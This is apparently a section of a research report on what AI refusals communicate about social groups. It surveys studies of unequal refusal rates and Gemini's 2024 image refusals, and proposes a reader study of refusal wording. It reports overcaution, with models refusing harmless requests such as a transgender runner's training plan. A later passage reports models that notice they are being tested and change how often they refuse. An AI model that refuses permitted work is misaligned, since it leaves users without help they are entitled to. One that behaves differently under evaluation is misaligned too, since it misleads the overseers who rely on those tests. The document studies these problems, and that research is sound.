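### Google's image generator in 2024

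In the best-known dispute over unequal refusals, users complained in February 2024 that Google's Gemini app drew historical figures with implausible ethnicities and refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped the app from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained in a blog post that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense. He added that the model had become much more cautious over time than Google intended and had treated harmless requests as sensitive. He wrote that a user who asks for a picture of a white veterinarian with a dog should get one.

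Google said nobody had decided to exclude white people, but many users took Gemini's refusals as hostility towards white people. These users had asked for ordinary pictures, as in the Copilot case, so few could have thought Gemini was protecting the group from insult. In Khorramrouz and Levy's test, the gap in refusals between Mexicans and Americans looks like protection only because the requests were for abuse.

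### Evidence that groups matter less than requests

Some comparisons find no pattern favouring or disfavouring particular groups. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) asked three models about men, women, heterosexuals and four sexual or gender minorities. Some prompts asked how society sees each group, and others asked for a story or a description of a character. Refusals varied somewhat between groups but depended more on the type of prompt. GPT-3.5 never refused the questions about society's views. When models refused the writing prompts, they tended to apologize and say they couldn't generalize based on gender or sexual orientation.

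An even-handed rule against stereotyping would produce roughly this pattern. But the study was about stereotypes and covered refusals only in an appendix. With only 50 pieces of writing per group from each model, it could easily have missed a modest gap. Gemini also refused about a third of the prompts in early trials, and the researchers turned off its safety settings before the main experiment. The result still shows that a large gap between groups isn't inevitable, even on a sensitive subject.

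In other cases, a model refuses more often for some groups than for others, but the pattern is hard to explain as an attitude toward those groups. *VISTA* (2026) tested six models on questions about people in photographs. Four of them hardly ever refused. Qwen2-VL, a Chinese model, refused 51% of the time when the person was Asian, compared with 37% for white people and 35% for Black people. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision also refused most often for Asian people (65%), but it refused less often for Middle Eastern people (49%) than for any other group, including white people (58%). Qwen2-VL's usual stated reason was that nobody should judge people by their appearance. That is reasonable, but it applies equally to everyone in the photographs, so it doesn't explain the gap. No obvious theory about which groups the models value or fear predicts both models' patterns.

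### When the user belongs to the group

In Case C, the refusal leaves the runner without her training plan, so refusing people like her more often doesn't straightforwardly protect them. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation in *Refusal as Silence*, using GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that could read images. They varied how the user described their gender and asked the model to classify the person in a photograph as male or female. The model refused significantly more often when the user claimed to be transgender or non-binary than when the user claimed to be a man or a woman.

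An earlier version of the study, *A Sociotechnical Lens for Evaluating Computer Vision Models* (2024), describes a design with 630 photographs of single faces and 20 user descriptions, which combined four genders with five racial groups. A typical prompt read, "I identify as Asian, and I am transgender," then continued with how the user would answer if asked the gender of the person in the photograph, leaving the model to fill in the number for "female" or "male".

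This wording may reflect learned caution rather than hostility. To comply, GPT-4V had to speak for a transgender person and sort a stranger into one of two categories based on a face, which many transgender people would object to doing. But the user had asked for the classification, and a man who made the same request was more likely to get it. Withholding help because of an assumption about what a transgender person ought to want is patronizing, whatever the training was meant to achieve. The researchers treat refusals as a form of communication that can limit some people's access to knowledge, and their result supports this, though only for one old model and one unusual task.

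A broader test suggests that the effects of identity have shrunk in many newer models. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating how polite a text is, and rating how offensive it is. Most prompts asked how one of 15 personas, such as a Muslim or a transgender woman, would label the text. The user hadn't claimed to be any of them, so the results are only indirect evidence about how models treat users from those groups.

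Averaged over all the models, the refusal rate was 1.4% for the logic task and 14.7% for rating offensiveness. The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task and then the persona. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the offensiveness prompts, while Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier research had probably overestimated the effect of personas. However, that effect grew between generations of Google's Gemma models. The first generation hardly refused at all, but Gemma 2 9B refused 13% of the offensiveness prompts that mentioned a persona and almost none of those that didn't.

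Models refused most often for the Black persona (14.7% on average), then the white persona (12.3%), ahead of the transgender and Muslim personas at around 8%. The able-bodied and male personas had the lowest rates, at just over 4%. The models seem to have been reacting partly to any explicit mention of being Black or white, because hostility or protectiveness towards minorities alone wouldn't explain why the white persona came second.

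*Behavioral Coherence* (2025) gives a more extreme example of how much refusals depend on the model. The researchers had several models play women answering a survey about abortion. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused, for about 9% of the 627 characters, and its refusal rate varied widely with age and religiosity. The rate was 60% for characters aged 15 to 18 but 7% for those aged 19 to 24, and 43% for very religious characters but 8% for somewhat religious ones. A model might understandably be cautious about a 15-year-old and abortion, but a woman's religious devotion is a less obvious reason to refuse to answer a survey as her.

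### Saying who you are

Users don't usually state their race before asking a question, but the way they write may reveal something about them. Haq and Saldías (2026) compared these two signals in *Dialect vs Demographics*. They gave models about 2,200 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. In some versions, the user introduced himself as a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, he said nothing about himself but phrased the instruction in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. A control version used standard English with no introduction.

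One of the two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B, never refused. The other was Google's Gemma 3 12B, whose results were as follows.

| How the user came across | Failed to complete the sentence |
|---|---|
| Said he was Black | 28.9% |
| Said he was white | 20.7% |
| Said he was Singaporean | 18.8% |
| Wrote in African American English | 5.4% |
| Wrote in standard English, with no introduction | 4.5% |
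| Wrote in Singlish | 0.8% |

Of the 1,743 failures across all six versions, 97.8% were deflections, meaning requests that the user finish his thought or provide the full prompt. Only 38 were open refusals. The user who said he was white received 15 of these, more than any other user. A researcher who looked only for phrases such as "I cannot" would have missed nearly all the failures and might have concluded that Gemma was biased against white users.

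Haq and Saldías argue that honest confusion about unfinished sentences should have been equally common in every version, because the sentences were the same. This is their answer to the objection that asking for the rest of a sentence is a natural reaction and not a refusal. But Gemma completed 706 of the sentences in some versions and not in others. Their argument works well for the comparison between the Black and white users, whose prompts differed by a single word, because the 8-point gap between them is hard to explain except by that word.

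It works less well for the comparison between users who introduced themselves and users who didn't. The introductions also mentioned a job and said "I need help with this", which may have made Gemma expect a conversation. Saying that he was white raised a user's failure rate by about 16 points over the control, and saying that he was Black raised it by about 24, so the white user's increase was roughly two-thirds of the Black user's. For the same reason, Haq and Saldías exaggerate in calling dialect a "jailbreak" that gets users past the model's defences. The user who wrote in African American English did slightly worse than the control, and he did better than the user who said he was Black mainly because he hadn't introduced himself.

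Even when Gemma completed the sentence, it could treat the user differently. In one example, it described anarchism in Algeria to the man who had said he was Black and then wished him luck with his sales work, which it didn't do for the others. Haq and Saldías call this the "Chaperone Effect". One friendly remark proves little, but they also cite earlier work by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, who found that three leading models withheld information more often from users described as less educated, less fluent in English or foreign, and were more likely to talk down to them.

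These findings change what would count as a fair comparison for the runner in Case C. If her friend got an eight-week schedule without saying anything about herself, the difference might have little to do with the runner being transgender, because the assistant might be cautious with anyone who mentions a personal detail. A fairer comparison would be with users who mention being left-handed or being a mother of two. If those users get a schedule, then something about being transgender made the difference.

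The assistant might still have a medical reason for refusing, since someone who has recently had surgery may need a doctor's advice before running ten kilometres. But the runner mentioned no surgery, and the assistant could have written the plan and suggested seeing a doctor if she had health concerns. Its reply best fits the reading that it sees her as fragile, because it was kind but assumed that she couldn't safely do what it helps other beginners do.

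### What one user can learn

Researchers can find these gaps because they send thousands of requests, while the runner sends only one. In Haq and Saldías's experiment, Gemma failed the Black user 28.9% of the time and the white user 20.7% of the time. Suppose a Black user wants to know whether Gemma treats him worse than a white user, and he starts out thinking that either rate is equally likely to apply to him. If Gemma deflects his first request, the chance that he is being treated worse rises only from 50% to 58% under the listener model. To have a good chance of detecting a gap of that size by the usual statistical standards, he would need to make about 430 requests as himself and another 430 as a white man.

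Because a model can refuse a request once and grant it the next time, chance can also make it look biased when it treats groups the same. Suppose a model refuses a fifth of all such requests at random, whichever group they mention. If a user tries one request about gay people and the same request about straight people, there is a 16% chance that the model will refuse only the one about gay people. If a thousand users try this, about 160 of them will have a pair of screenshots that seems to prove discrimination. People are likely to share these pairs, and those who see them won't know about the other 840. But refusal rates do sometimes differ by group. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), which tested requests to alter photographs, found that OpenAI's GPT refused requests involving gay and straight identities at different rates.

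Published refusal rates can establish whether a model treats groups differently on a given set of requests, but they can't show what message users receive, because users respond to the replies they have seen. A model can refuse one group more often than another without any individual user noticing, in which case the people it disadvantages lose help without feeling insulted. Thousands of people can also come to believe that a model despises them even though it refuses all groups at the same rate.

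The runner can easily test whether the assistant refused because she said she is transgender. She can open a new conversation and ask for the plan again without mentioning it. One more reply would be weak evidence, since the assistant might have given her a schedule the second time anyway. But if she does get a schedule, she will probably conclude that she has to keep quiet about who she is to be treated as a runner.

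## How to measure what a refusal communicates

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the reply "that's too sensitive" suggests to users that being gay is shameful. The developer could examine the reply's wording, ask readers what they infer from it, ask how it makes them feel, or test whether it changes their beliefs about what other people think, none of which can be learned by counting refusals. A refusal can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

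### Four things to measure

| What to measure | A question about Case A | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the text | Does the reply apologize, give a reason or express disapproval? | Label the replies |
| Inferences | Does the reader think the assistant treats being gay as something bad? | Ask readers what the reply suggested |
| Feelings | Is the reader hurt, annoyed or untroubled? | Ask readers to rate their reactions |
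| Perceived norms | How many people does the reader think disapprove of being gay? | Survey people who have seen different replies |

Text features are the quickest to measure, since an AI model can label thousands of replies in an afternoon. Li and colleagues' coding scheme already covers reasons, apologies and disapproval. But an implied message may leave nothing in the text to label. For example, a coder looking for disapproval would find none in the assistant's friendly reply to the runner in Case C.

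OpenAI's evaluation of political bias, published in October 2025, scores whether a reply invalidates the user separately from whether it refuses. This improves on counting refusals, because a model can decline politely or answer with contempt. But it still scores only the text, and users might feel dismissed by a reply that passes.

Readers can also draw an insulting inference without feeling insulted. Thurgood Marshall knew that the tourists in the elevator had taken him for its operator, and he enjoyed it. People can also dislike a refusal without inferring anything insulting from it, as participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment did when the AI merely lacked the answer.

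Measuring how people feel about a refusal also takes more than one scale. In *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025), people rated robots' replies to unsafe commands on separate seven-point scales, including trust, empathy and blame. In one scenario, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot either says it is worried that someone could get hurt or offers to fetch a dolly. Refusals that offered an alternative scored highest for trust, while those that expressed concern scored highest for empathy. A developer who measured only trust would therefore choose a different refusal from one who measured only empathy.

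A perceived norm is a person's belief about what others commonly do or accept. It can change while the person's own opinion stays the same, so a researcher has to ask about both.

For Anderson and Pildes, the measurements that involve readers would be evidence of what a refusal expresses, but they couldn't settle it.

### A robot that asks which computer to knock over

Some of the closest experiments come from Tom Williams, Ryan Blake Jackson and their colleagues at the Colorado School of Mines, who study how people interpret robots. They began with replies that seem to accept a bad command. Robots that can ask for clarification usually do so as soon as a command is ambiguous, before checking whether it is acceptable. A robot told to punch Sean might ask which Sean. This sounds alarming because, under Grice's maxims, the question implies that the robot would punch at least one of them. A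 cooperative speaker who would never punch anyone would have no reason to ask. Even if the robot later refuses to punch Sean Bailey, it still hasn't ruled out punching the other Sean.

Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, showed 58 Americans videos of a humanoid robot called Pepper in a laboratory where a computer had been running an experiment all night. The participants rated whether they thought it would be permissible for Pepper to knock over one of the computers, and whether Pepper would think so. Half then watched someone tell Pepper to inspect "the computer", and Pepper asked whether to inspect the one on the left or the right. The other half watched the same exchange with "knock over" in place of "inspect". Everyone then answered the two questions again.

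Ratings of permissibility rose more in the "knock over" group, by about one standard deviation on each question. This is a large effect, since a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average. With so few people, the estimates are imprecise, and the plausible range is about 0.5 to 1.6 standard deviations. Still, people ended up thinking that the robot saw less wrong with knocking over a computer, and they saw less wrong with it themselves.

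The robot's question may not have caused this, because the two groups also heard different commands. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that people may have decided knocking over a computer was acceptable because a member of the laboratory had calmly asked for it, or that mentioning the idea several times may have made it seem less outrageous.

In their next experiment, reported in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), Jackson and Williams kept the command the same and varied Pepper's reply. They showed 80 people a video in which someone alone in an office decides to take a bonus and asks Pepper to steal the cash box. In one version, Pepper asks whether to steal the green box or the red one, and in the other it says it can't steal either because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the refusal rated the theft as less permissible and were more likely to think that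 Pepper would too.

The evidence that the refusal made a difference was much stronger for people's ratings of Pepper's view than for their own views. Jackson and Williams measured this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The ratings of Pepper's view were about 12,900 times as likely if the refusal made a difference as if it didn't, compared with about 19 times for people's own views. Since the same people answered both questions, the reply seems to have affected what they thought of the robot more than what they thought of stealing.

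This time nobody gave ratings beforehand, so the experiment can't show whether the question weakened people's objection to stealing or the refusal strengthened it. An AI assistant's developer would be glad to strengthen the norm against theft, but if refusals can do that, the assistant's refusal to discuss gay actors might also strengthen a norm against mentioning gay people.

Both experiments measured participants' own opinions of a single act, a few minutes after they watched a video. Neither measured what participants believed other people thought, or any change in behaviour.

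Jackson and Williams also compared their first video experiment with an earlier one in which people read a dialogue and imagined that the robot was questioning them. The problematic question had much the same effect on people who only watched someone else talk to the robot. Jackson and Williams want further research before concluding that onlookers are as easily influenced as participants. If they are, researchers can learn a lot by showing people other users' conversations, which is how the man with the screenshot saw the refusal in Case A.

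### When a refusal is too harsh

The same laboratory tested whether a refusal should be as forceful as the request is bad. In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) had 58 people watch the robot Pepper teach two students the game Battleship. When one student leaves to take a phone call, the other asks Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. Pepper answers with a pointed question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"). Each participant saw all four combinations of request and reply.

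Participants found the rebuke far too harsh for the student who wanted a hint, and this was the only combination that clearly made them like Pepper less. The rebuke seemed about right for the wallet. There was weak evidence that the gentle question was too mild for the wallet, but it didn't make Pepper less likeable. Jackson and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of gentleness.

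Pepper's choice of reply made no noticeable difference to how bad people thought the request was, or how permissible they thought it would be for Pepper to comply. A researcher who measured only these moral judgments would have called the rebuke for the hint harmless, even though it worsened people's feelings about the robot. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the apparent conflict with the experiments on clarifying questions arises because neither of these replies implied that Pepper was willing to comply.

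With only two requests and two replies, the experiment can't establish a general rule. It does suggest that people would react badly to a rebuke in Case A, where the user has at most been a little nosy. It also shows why researchers need a baseline. Before Pepper had refused anything, people rated it as too polite and too direct, at about 60 on scales where 50 was ideal. Without those ratings, a researcher might have attributed the high scores to the refusals.

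Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, tried to turn the idea of a proportionate response into a formula. For each person who hears a reply, they calculate its moral benefit as:

benefit = |actual severity − severity the listener had assumed| − |actual severity − severity the reply conveys|

The vertical bars mean the size of the gap between two numbers, regardless of which is larger. Suppose that asking whether an actor is gay rates 2 out of 10 for severity, and an onlooker had assumed it was a 1. A reply that treats the question as a 2 has a benefit of 1 − 0, or 1. A reply that treats it as a 7 has a benefit of 1 − 5, or −4, because it leaves the onlooker with a worse estimate than before. The model then adds up the benefits for all the listeners and subtracts the embarrassment to the person who asked.

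Wen and Williams call their model naive and list much that it omits, including the feelings of victims and bystanders. That omission is serious in Case A, because a gay onlooker who hears the assistant treat the question as a grave offence may conclude that being gay is grave too.

### What a court ruling did to perceived norms

The robot experiments don't show whether a message can change people's beliefs about society. The best evidence on that comes from research on law. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (Tankard and Paluck, 2017) examines how Americans reacted to the June 2015 ruling that gave same-sex couples nationwide the right to marry.

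The Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms* describes an experiment run before the ruling. One group read a made-up expert opinion that the Court would very probably rule in favour of same-sex marriage, and the other read that this was very unlikely. People who expected a favourable ruling thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, and were also more supportive themselves.

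Tankard and Paluck then surveyed 1,063 other people five times, before and after the real ruling. Perceived public support jumped just afterwards and was still higher weeks later, but people's own attitudes didn't change. This was true of both liberals and conservatives. Tankard suggests that other commitments, such as religious belief, keep personal opinions from changing. That doesn't explain why attitudes moved in the experiment, although people there answered just after reading the prediction.

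Perceived norms matter even when people's own opinions don't change, because people often act on what they think others accept. If an assistant's refusals shifted perceived norms as the ruling did, but in the opposite direction, users might conclude that society disapproves of gay people without becoming more disapproving themselves. A survey of users' own attitudes would not detect that change, yet a gay teenager who drew the same conclusion might decide not to come out.

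A message can also shift perceived norms in the direction opposite to the one it implies. In *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights* (2023), Clark, Paluck and colleagues interviewed a panel of Americans before the leak of the Court's 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion, after the leak, and after the official ruling. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* reports that personal opinions again held steady after the leak, but people now thought more Americans supported legal abortion, even though the Court was about to restrict it. The shift was about half as large as the one after the marriage ruling. Researchers therefore can't assume that people who see an assistant avoid a topic will think the public disapproves of it, since some may decide the company is out of touch with the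 public.

Attitudes can also change. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes a study in which anti-gay bias fell about twice as fast after a state legalized same-sex marriage. In 15 states that hadn't legalized it themselves, bias rose after the federal ruling. The study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment, because states that legalized early may have differed in other ways, but it covers years rather than months.

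Applying these findings to AI assistants takes some caution. Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017) explains that people may treat the Court's decisions as a sign of public opinion because they see it as representing society. They may not see a chatbot that way. The marriage findings also describe Americans who were not LGBTQ, so they don't show how gay people read the ruling.

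### A proposed study of Case A

A developer could combine these methods to study the refusal in Case A. The design below is a proposal, and its scores are invented.

Each reader would see one short conversation in which a user asks about a fictional actor and the assistant declines to answer. Using a fictional actor ensures that readers have no existing beliefs about him and that the researchers don't spread rumours about a real person. The conversations would form minimal pairs, which differ in only one feature. The user would ask "Is he gay?" in half the conversations and "Is he engaged?" in the other half. The assistant would answer either "That's too sensitive for me to discuss" or "I don't guess about anyone's private life", and would always offer to talk about the actor's films.

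"Is he engaged?" is a better comparison for "Is he gay?" than "Is he straight?", which may seem more natural but would undermine the experiment. If an assistant finds it too sensitive to say whether someone is straight, readers will suspect that the question is sensitive because he might be gay. An engagement is also private, and people gossip about it, but hardly anyone considers it shameful.

The main question would be how the assistant seems to regard being gay (or engaged), from 1 for "nothing wrong with it" to 7 for "something very bad". The results might look like this:

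| The user asks | "Too sensitive" | "Anyone's private life" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is he gay?" | 4.2 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| "Is he engaged?" | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.2 |

Calling a question too sensitive makes its subject sound slightly bad even when the subject is an engagement, which accounts for 0.2 of the 0.8 points in the first row. The other 0.6 points are the extra negative effect of the wording when the question is about being gay. Statisticians call this difference between two differences an interaction. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the interaction is 0.3 standard deviations.

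Readers would also rate how the assistant seems to regard the person who asked, from "perfectly reasonable" to "prying". The refusal "I don't guess about anyone's private life" could make being gay sound ordinary but still make the user feel like a gossip. Further questions would cover the reader's own feelings, how many people out of 100 they think disapprove of gay people, whether they disapprove themselves, and whether they now think the actor is gay.

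A fifth version would test whether the assistant can cancel the inference. The user asks whether the actor is gay, and the assistant says "That's too sensitive for me to discuss. I'd say the same about a straight actor, and there's nothing shameful about being either." If readers give this reply lower scores than the plain "too sensitive" reply, the added sentence has worked at least partly. If the scores rise, it has backfired, perhaps because readers wonder why the assistant brought up shame. Scores for inference might fall while hurt feelings stay the same, which would suggest that readers believed the disclaimer but still minded that it was needed.

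The number of readers depends on the smallest effect the study should be able to detect. For a comparison of two groups, such as the plain "too sensitive" reply and the one with the disclaimer, the usual formula for detecting 0.3 standard deviations is:

readers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 175

The 1.96 reflects the convention that a result is significant if chance alone would produce one that extreme no more than 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. An interaction depends on four averages instead of two, and each adds its own random error, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. Detecting an interaction of 0.3 standard deviations therefore takes about 350 readers in each of the four cells, or 1,400 in all.

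The first robot experiment had 29 people per group. Detecting an effect of one standard deviation takes only about 16 per group, but the experiment would have detected an effect of 0.3 standard deviations only about a fifth of the time. A refusal to discuss an actor is more ambiguous than an offer to knock over a computer, so its effect could well be that small.

Readers with and without the trait may react differently, and a general sample can't show this. If 5% of 1,400 readers were gay, each cell would have only 17 or 18 gay readers. The researchers would have to recruit 1,400 gay readers and 1,400 others, plus 350 from each group for the cancellation version, for a total of 3,500. That is enough to measure the interaction within each group. It is also enough to show whether the choice between the two main wordings matters more to gay readers when the question is about being gay. Testing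 whether the interaction itself differs between the groups by 0.3 standard deviations would take about 5,600 readers in the main cells alone, so the researchers should probably leave that for later.

Researchers should name their main question in advance. If they test four unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, they have about a 19% chance of finding at least one effect that isn't there. They should also write several versions of each reply, since readers might be reacting to a quirk of one sentence, although the study would then need somewhat more readers.

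One short conversation probably won't change anyone's beliefs about society by much. Detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations would take almost 1,600 readers per group. A better test of perceived norms would survey people repeatedly, as Tankard and Paluck did, while those people use assistants that decline in different ways for a few weeks.

### Questions that put ideas into readers' heads

Asking readers whether the assistant thinks being gay is shameful may make them suspect it for the first time, so the survey should begin with an open question, such as "What, if anything, did this reply suggest to you?" People who don't know which version each reader saw can then sort the answers. If many readers tick "something very bad" on the scale but hardly any mention it unprompted, the scale probably overstates what the refusal communicated.

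Jackson and Williams took a risk of this kind when they told participants at the start that robots should behave ethically. They did so because their first round of questions would raise the subject anyway, and they wanted everyone in the same frame of mind throughout. The Case A study can avoid the problem by skipping the first round, since random assignment already makes the groups comparable. But readers would then have no reference point for their ratings, which is why Jackson, Wen and Williams showed every participant all four combinations. As a compromise, everyone could first rate the same ordinary reply about something else, such as the weather.

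The scales also assume that the assistant has a view, and many people will reject that assumption. In Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, 370 people read about a robot that gave advice on a life-or-death decision in a mine. When asked how much blame the robot deserved and why, 38.9% rejected the idea that a robot could meaningfully be blamed. The researchers excluded these people from the analysis, which made sense for comparing blame for different advice, but excluding them from a study of refusals would exaggerate the share of readers who take offence. The survey should offer "it has no view" as an answer, then ask what the refusal suggests about the company.

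### Whose reactions to count

An average can hide a refusal that most readers ignore and a few find degrading. Suppose gay readers score the "too sensitive" reply at 5.5 and everyone else scores it at 3. If gay readers are 5% of users, the overall average is 3.1, and the developer may see no problem. The researchers should therefore report each group's scores separately. A larger sample won't settle how much weight to give each group, because that is an ethical judgment.

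*Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups* argues that law often influences people by changing the norms of the groups they identify with, rather than by persuading them one at a time. When a survey asks what "most people" think, someone at a conservative church and someone in a gay choir may have very different people in mind. Answers about perceived norms would be easier to interpret if the survey asked about friends, family and the country separately.

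### AI judges as substitutes for readers

Recruiting 3,500 readers is expensive, so developers often have an AI model grade replies instead. This can work for features of the text. For example, GPT-5.5's labels mostly agreed with Li and colleagues' own. Even for these features, the choice of judge can change the results a lot. When Hasan and Biswas switched judges, one model's measured rate of harmful content rose tenfold.

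Predicting what people will infer or feel is a different task. The reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested were also used in place of human readers, and they undervalued the style of refusal that people minded least. A judge may give a single answer where audiences disagree, and its answer can't be assumed to represent the views of gay readers.

The proposed study could check this by having an AI judge read the same conversations and answer the same survey, then comparing its scores with the readers' scores. The judge would have to reproduce the differences between wordings and, when told to predict each group's answers, the differences between gay and straight readers. Matching the overall average would not be enough, since a judge could do that by giving everything a 3. If the judge passed, the developer could use it to screen new wordings, then confirm the most promising ones with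 people.

### Models that change

An assistant may stop calling a request "too sensitive" before a study of its refusals is finished. Dai and colleagues built their monitoring system because most audits test a model only once. They repeated the same requests every two weeks and found that GPT-4.1's refusals of material about Israel rose substantially in August 2025, and that GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion in early September. OpenAI had announced neither change. Texas legislators had just passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who distribute abortion drugs by mail, but the timing could be a coincidence, so Dai and colleagues offer the bill only as a starting point for investigation.

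A developer can protect the Case A study from such changes by measuring what readers infer from "too sensitive" separately from how often the assistant says it. The findings about readers remain useful after the assistant stops using the phrase. The frequency applies only to a particular model in a particular month, so only repeated testing can keep it current. Those tests would have to save the full replies, the date and the model's version, since a refusal rate can stay level while the wording changes completely.

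### Models that suspect a test

The readers in the Case A study would see replies written by the researchers, so it doesn't matter for that part whether a model can recognize a test. It does matter for monitoring, because if a model refuses more often or phrases things more carefully when it suspects a test, the results won't describe what users see. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes remark in it that a request looks like a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports such remarks in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and the set of requests.

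Researchers can't solve this just by discarding the replies in which a model mentions being tested. Feng and colleagues identified the neurons (individual units) in the model QwQ-32B whose activity differed most between sentences about being tested and the rest of its reasoning. When they held 5,000 of these neurons at their normal level, the model almost stopped mentioning tests and refused fewer harmful requests. But refusals fell even in runs where the model hadn't mentioned a test, and Feng and colleagues attribute only 4% to 10% of the fall to the written remarks about tests.

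About half of the fall occurred because the same neurons also push the model towards refusing. Suppressing a model's suspicion internally therefore also has a flaw, because it can make the model refuse less for reasons unrelated to the test. These findings come from requests that were meant to be harmful, and the effect on harmless questions could be smaller.

A simpler precaution is to make the test look like ordinary use. The researchers could ask about each actor in a new conversation, in the casual wording people use, to avoid giving the model a long list of nearly identical questions. They could then compare the replies with refusals from real conversations that users have agreed to share. If "too sensitive" appears in users' conversations but seldom in the test, the test is missing important refusals that users receive.

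## Whether training against harm alone can avoid stigmatizing signals

Harm-only training scores a reply by how useful it is and how much harm its content could cause, and ignores what the reply implies about people. The hope is that an assistant taught to withhold only dangerous content might show no prejudice in its refusals. This training probably removes many bad refusals, but it can't guarantee that the remaining ones are free of stigmatizing signals. A developer that has measured what its assistant's refusals imply could also correct the bad ones one by one.

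### A score for usefulness and safety

A simple version of harm-only training gives each practice reply this score:

score = usefulness × safety

Both numbers run from 0 to 1. A working recipe for nerve gas might be very useful to the person who asked, but its safety is 0, so it scores 0. A reply that helps nobody also scores close to 0, even if it is perfectly safe. The model scores well only by being as useful as it safely can.

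OpenAI used this formula to train GPT-5, according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). Its version of the usefulness score also gives credit for "transparent, well-reasoned refusals", so the training doesn't target harm alone. But a well-reasoned refusal can still insult someone, so the score only partly captures what a refusal implies.

### Refusals that tie

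Suppose that in Case A there is no public evidence about whether the actor is gay. Any guess could start a rumour, so assume guessing has a safety of 0. The assistant could reply "I don't guess about anyone's private life" or "I wouldn't make an allegation like that about anyone". Both replies withhold a guess, and the assistant would offer to talk about the actor's films after either one. If each has a safety of 1 and a usefulness of 0.2, each scores 0.2. The second reply makes being gay sound like an offence, but the formula doesn't penalize it for that.

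Developers often train a model to score well without straying too far from how it already writes. In an idealized version of this method, training changes the probability of each reply as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets how strongly the model is kept close to its original behavior. The formula multiplies the probabilities of replies with equal scores by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. If an assistant guesses 60% of the time before training, gives the neutral refusal 28% of the time and gives the insulting one 12% of the time, training that nearly eliminates guessing will leave it with about 70% neutral refusals and 30% insulting ones. The insulting reply becomes two and a half times as common without anyone having rewarded the insult.

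A model that was already polite will mostly refuse politely, but not because of the harm score. Depending on their instructions, people who grade usefulness might also mark down a reply that insults the user, so polite refusals would score higher. To compare finished models, Yuan and colleagues had an AI model rate the helpfulness of safe replies from 1 to 4. A flat refusal gets a 1, apparently whatever its tone. A reply that doesn't do the task but offers safety education or general advice about well-being gets a 2. In Case C, "I can't write training plans" would therefore get a 1, while a reply that treats the transgender runner as a patient by referring her to a healthcare provider could get a 2.

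### Messages that come from a comparison

In Case B, the assistant jokes about Germans but not about Nigerians, and the message comes from the contrast. The scoring models that Yuan and colleagues describe receive only one request and the final reply to it. Suppose both jokes would be mild, and a grader gives 0.5 to telling either joke and 0.5 to declining. There are four possible policies.

| Request about Germans | Request about Nigerians | Total score |
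|---|---|---|
| Joke | Joke | 1.0 |
| Refusal | Refusal | 1.0 |
| Joke | Refusal | 1.0 |
| Refusal | Joke | 1.0 |

If graders score each reply separately, no set of scores can rank both even-handed policies above both uneven ones. Adding the totals for the two even-handed policies always gives the same result as adding the totals for the two uneven ones, because both sums contain the same four scores.

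A developer can still make an even-handed policy score highest, for example by deciding that both jokes are fine and rewarding both. But someone has to make that decision for every kind of request, and small inconsistencies in scoring can undo it. If graders score the joke about Germans at 0.55, the one about Nigerians at 0.45, and each refusal at 0.5, the highest-scoring policy is to joke about Germans and refuse to joke about Nigerians. Asking graders to compare two replies to the same request doesn't help, because they don't see how the assistant answered the request about the other group.

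### Refusing by topic

The score is also only as good as the estimate of harm, which can depend on particular words. *XSTest* (2023) drew attention to this problem with 250 harmless prompts, including questions such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Words for groups of people can have the same effect. Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 8B refused harmless prompts about Jewish people about twice as often as harmless prompts in general. That model dates from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but developers still treat this as a current problem. Anthropic, for example, wants Claude to avoid judging a request harmful "based on superficial features rather than careful consideration".

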